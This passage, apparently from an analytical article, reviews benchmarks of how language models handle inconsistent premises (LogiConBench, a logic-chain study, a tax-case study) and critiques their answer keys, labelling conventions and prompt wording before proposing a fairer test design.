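- **A:** The shop is open or Ulla is not at work.
- **B:** The shop is open.
- **C:** Sam is at home and the shop is not open.

Three statements have 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false:

| A | B | C | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | No | B and C conflict |
| True | True | False | Yes | The shop is open |
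| True | False | True | Yes | The shop is closed, Ulla is not at work, Sam is at home |
| True | False | False | Yes | The shop is closed, Ulla is not at work, Sam is out |
| False | True | True | No | B and C conflict |
| False | True | False | No | If B is true, A must be true |
| False | False | True | Yes | The shop is closed, Ulla is at work, Sam is at home |
| False | False | False | Yes | The shop is closed, Ulla is at work, Sam is out |

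The right answer lists the five possible combinations. The appendix also lists five, but it includes false–true–false, which is impossible, and leaves out true–false–false.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95% on older consistency tests such as BeliefBank and EntailmentBank. The next table shows the results, in percent, for these two models and three others on the new benchmark. In the easier task, the model only has to judge whether one given combination is possible. The prompts included three solved examples with their reasoning.

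| Model | Judging one combination, 2 statements | Judging one combination, 5 statements | Full list, 2 statements | Full list, 3 | Full list, 4 | Full list, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 41.3 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.7 | 89.7 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 84.2 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5 | 74.7 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
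| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.1 | 67.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 has the best average that *LogiConBench* reports on full lists, at 34%. As in ZebraLogic, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, and the list for five statements has to cover 32 combinations.

### Faults in the answer key

Wrong labels may explain some of the low scores. The program checks a combination of truth values only against the relations along the route that connects the statements, so it can miss a conflict. For example, if "p" and "not p, or q" are both true, then q must be true, so "p and q" must be true as well. But if the route runs from "p and q" to "p", then to "not p", and then to "not p, or q", no single relation along it rules out "p and q" being false while the other two statements are true, so the program would accept that combination as possible.

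Mistakes of this type make the program label some impossible combinations as possible, but never the reverse. A perfect reasoner would therefore score 100% on combinations labelled impossible and less on those labelled possible. The two strongest models come close to this pattern. With five statements, GPT-5 scored 99.8% on combinations labelled impossible and 79.6% on those labelled possible, while Grok 4 Fast scored 100% and 79.3%.

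The paper attributes this gap to a bias in the models, but wrong labels could also explain it. A solver could settle this by checking each combination against the full statements. A table for a harder version of the easier task also contains accuracies above 100%, so some of the published results are clearly wrong. The 34% figure is therefore weak evidence that models can't reason about consistency.

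### A chain with a contradicted middle step

In *LogiConBench*, the model decides which statements can be true together. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) instead give the model contradictory premises and an ordinary question about what follows. They tested 16 open-weight models in three phases, using random strings as names so that general knowledge couldn't help. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

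| Phase | What varies | Chain length | Right answer | Problems per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of the chain, from 1 to 128 rules | 1–128 | True | 20 |
| 2 | Number of distractors, from 1 to 128 | 4 | True | 20 |
| 3 | Position of a contradiction and number of distractors | 5 | Indeterminate | 20 for each position |

In phase 3, a model is given the fact that X₀ is true, five rules that lead from X₀ to X₁ and so on up to X₅, and another premise that X₂ is false. It is then asked whether X₅ is true. The model can't find the conflict just by comparing the contradictory premise with the question, because it has to work out that X₀ leads to X₂.

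Most models did well on long chains. All seven instruction-tuned models, which give short answers without reasoning at length, solved every problem with 128 rules. Seven of the nine reasoning models scored at least 95% at that length, and the other two scored 85% and 70%.

Distractors had a limited effect on accuracy. Most models stayed accurate with 32 distractors, and the lowest score with 128 was 80%. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-R1 14B, which fell to 65% with 64 distractors.

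Contradictions had a much larger effect. Islam and colleagues usually stopped testing a model in a phase once it scored below 95%, so most of the phase 3 results are for problems with one distractor. The next table shows the percentage of "Indeterminate" answers each model gave on 40 problems, half with the contradiction before the chain and half with it after.

| Model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last | Both | 95% confidence interval |
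|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 75 | 70 | 72.5 | 57–84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 55 | 90 | 72.5 | 57–84 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50 | 85 | 67.5 | 52–80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 50 | 75 | 62.5 | 47–76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 60 | 42.5 | 29–58 |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning version | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 3–20 |
| Each of five small instruction-tuned models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–9 |

The two larger instruction-tuned models attempted 320 problems each, with up to 128 distractors, and got one right between them.

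Four of the small reasoning models scored 25 to 35 points higher when the contradiction came last, close to the question, but DeepSeek-R1 14B and the larger-panel version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored higher when it came first. No clear pattern held across all models, and with only 20 problems for each position, some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Did the models miss the contradiction?

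Islam and colleagues found the lowest accuracy on inconsistent premises. But a program that always answered "True" would score 100% in the first two phases and 0% in the third, and the instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly the same. Their scores therefore can't show whether they followed the chains or noticed the contradiction. The instruction-tuned models also had only 128 tokens per answer, while the reasoning models had up to 8,192.

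The results for reasoning models are more informative. For example, contradictions evidently changed the answers of gpt-oss 20B, which answered "True" to every 128-rule problem that it finished but "Indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory problems.

The prompt is another weakness. It tells the model to rely only on the rules provided, but doesn't tell it to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Many people would take that word to mean that the premises contain too little information to settle the question. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the difference in correct answers between the phases.

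### Six answers to one question

Classical logic doesn't single out "Indeterminate" either, since inconsistent premises entail every answer. Two other papers handle the choice differently.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) labels every question about contradictory premises "False". By this standard, GPT-4o got 56.0% of 800 questions right, and Gemma 3 4B got 43.9%. Three smaller models got every problem right in its original, consistent form but scored 0% on the contradictory versions. They got credit only if they answered every question about a theory correctly, so 0% does not necessarily mean that they got every question wrong. After extra training in checking the premises first, two models reached 100% on the paper's own problems, which suggests that models can learn this kind of labelling convention from examples.

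"False" is still a poor label, because it makes both a statement and its negation false and doesn't distinguish finding a contradiction from failing to prove something.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to write problems as code for the solver Z3. Their scheme first checks whether the premises are consistent and gives inconsistent premises a separate status. If the premises are consistent, it classifies a statement as entailed, contradicted, or possible but not certain. Checking consistency first prevents a contradiction in the premises from passing as a proof.

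Suppose that Pavel is a cellist, every cellist is a musician, every musician gets into the museum free, and everyone who gets in free receives a map. Another premise states that Pavel is not a musician. Does he receive a map? The conventions give six different results:

| Convention | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Both "yes" and "no" | Inconsistent premises entail everything |
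| LogicNLI | "Entailment" | The rules lead forward to the map, and none leads to its negation |
| BoardgameQA | "Unknown" | The stated fact that Pavel is not a musician overrides the derived one, so the free-admission rule doesn't apply |
| Bao and colleagues | "False" | All questions about inconsistent premises get this label |
| Islam and colleagues | "Indeterminate" | The model should decline to choose |
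| Ganguly and colleagues | Inconsistent premises | The premises fail the first check |

Declining to choose is reasonable here. If we drop the premise that Pavel is not a musician, he receives a map. If we instead drop the premise that he is a cellist, we can't tell whether he does. The problem gives no reason to prefer either repair. But a model that answers "True" has followed a valid chain of rules, so without further instructions its answer isn't necessarily a logical mistake.

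### Newer models on contradictory tax cases

Islam and colleagues tested no closed models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Solving versus Verifying*, in which Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about US income tax. They made 108 contradictory versions of existing cases. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in 2017.

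The models first had to calculate the tax, or return an empty answer if the facts didn't determine it. In a separate test, they only had to check whether the facts were complete and consistent. The table's figures are percentages, and an answer within 10% of the correct amount counts as right.

| Model | Original cases right | Contradictory cases: no answer given | Contradictory cases: original answer given | Contradictory cases: conflict found when checking |
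|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 1.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 4.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 7.4 | 22.5 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 77.2 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without reasoning at length, which may explain their low accuracy on the original cases. The four more accurate models usually calculated the tax as if the contradictory sentence weren't there, but found most of the same conflicts when they had to check the facts. No model reported a conflict in more than 5.5% of the original cases, so they weren't just reporting conflicts everywhere.

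Detection also depended on how clear the conflict was. The four accurate models found 95% to 97% of the conflicts between joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having no dependents. A child isn't always a dependent under tax law, so some of these latter cases may not be real contradictions.

The instructions could explain part of the gap between solving and checking. The checking task listed "contradiction" as a possible answer, while the solving task, as Sadowski and Chudziak describe it, allowed an empty answer only if the facts didn't determine the tax. A third test that told models to leave the answer empty when facts conflict would show how much the wording matters. In the fictional map experiment, which explicitly offered such an option, o4-mini almost always reported the inconsistency.

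### What a fairer test would specify

A fairer version of the Logic Chain test would have four labels: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. The prompt would define each label, and each would be the correct answer equally often at every chain length and number of distractors. A model that always gave the same answer would then score 25% in every condition.

The prompt would also have to specify which questions a contradiction affects. If the theory about Pavel contains conflicting statements about the price of coffee, "inconsistent" could be the correct answer to every question or only to questions about coffee. Either convention is workable, but the theory doesn't indicate which one the designer chose.

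Each contradictory problem should have a nearly identical consistent partner. For example, changing the premise "Pavel is not a musician" to "Petra is not a musician" would remove the contradiction if no other premise mentioned Petra. A model would get credit only if it answered both problems correctly, so it couldn't do well by reporting a contradiction whenever a problem contained the word "not".

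Testers could run the same problems with and without the definition of "inconsistent" to tell whether a model missed the conflict or misunderstood the labels. They could also ask models to identify the conflicting premises, as HyperLogic does, which would reveal lucky guesses. All models should have enough tokens to reason before answering, and the test needs far more problems. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 20 problems and about five with 400.
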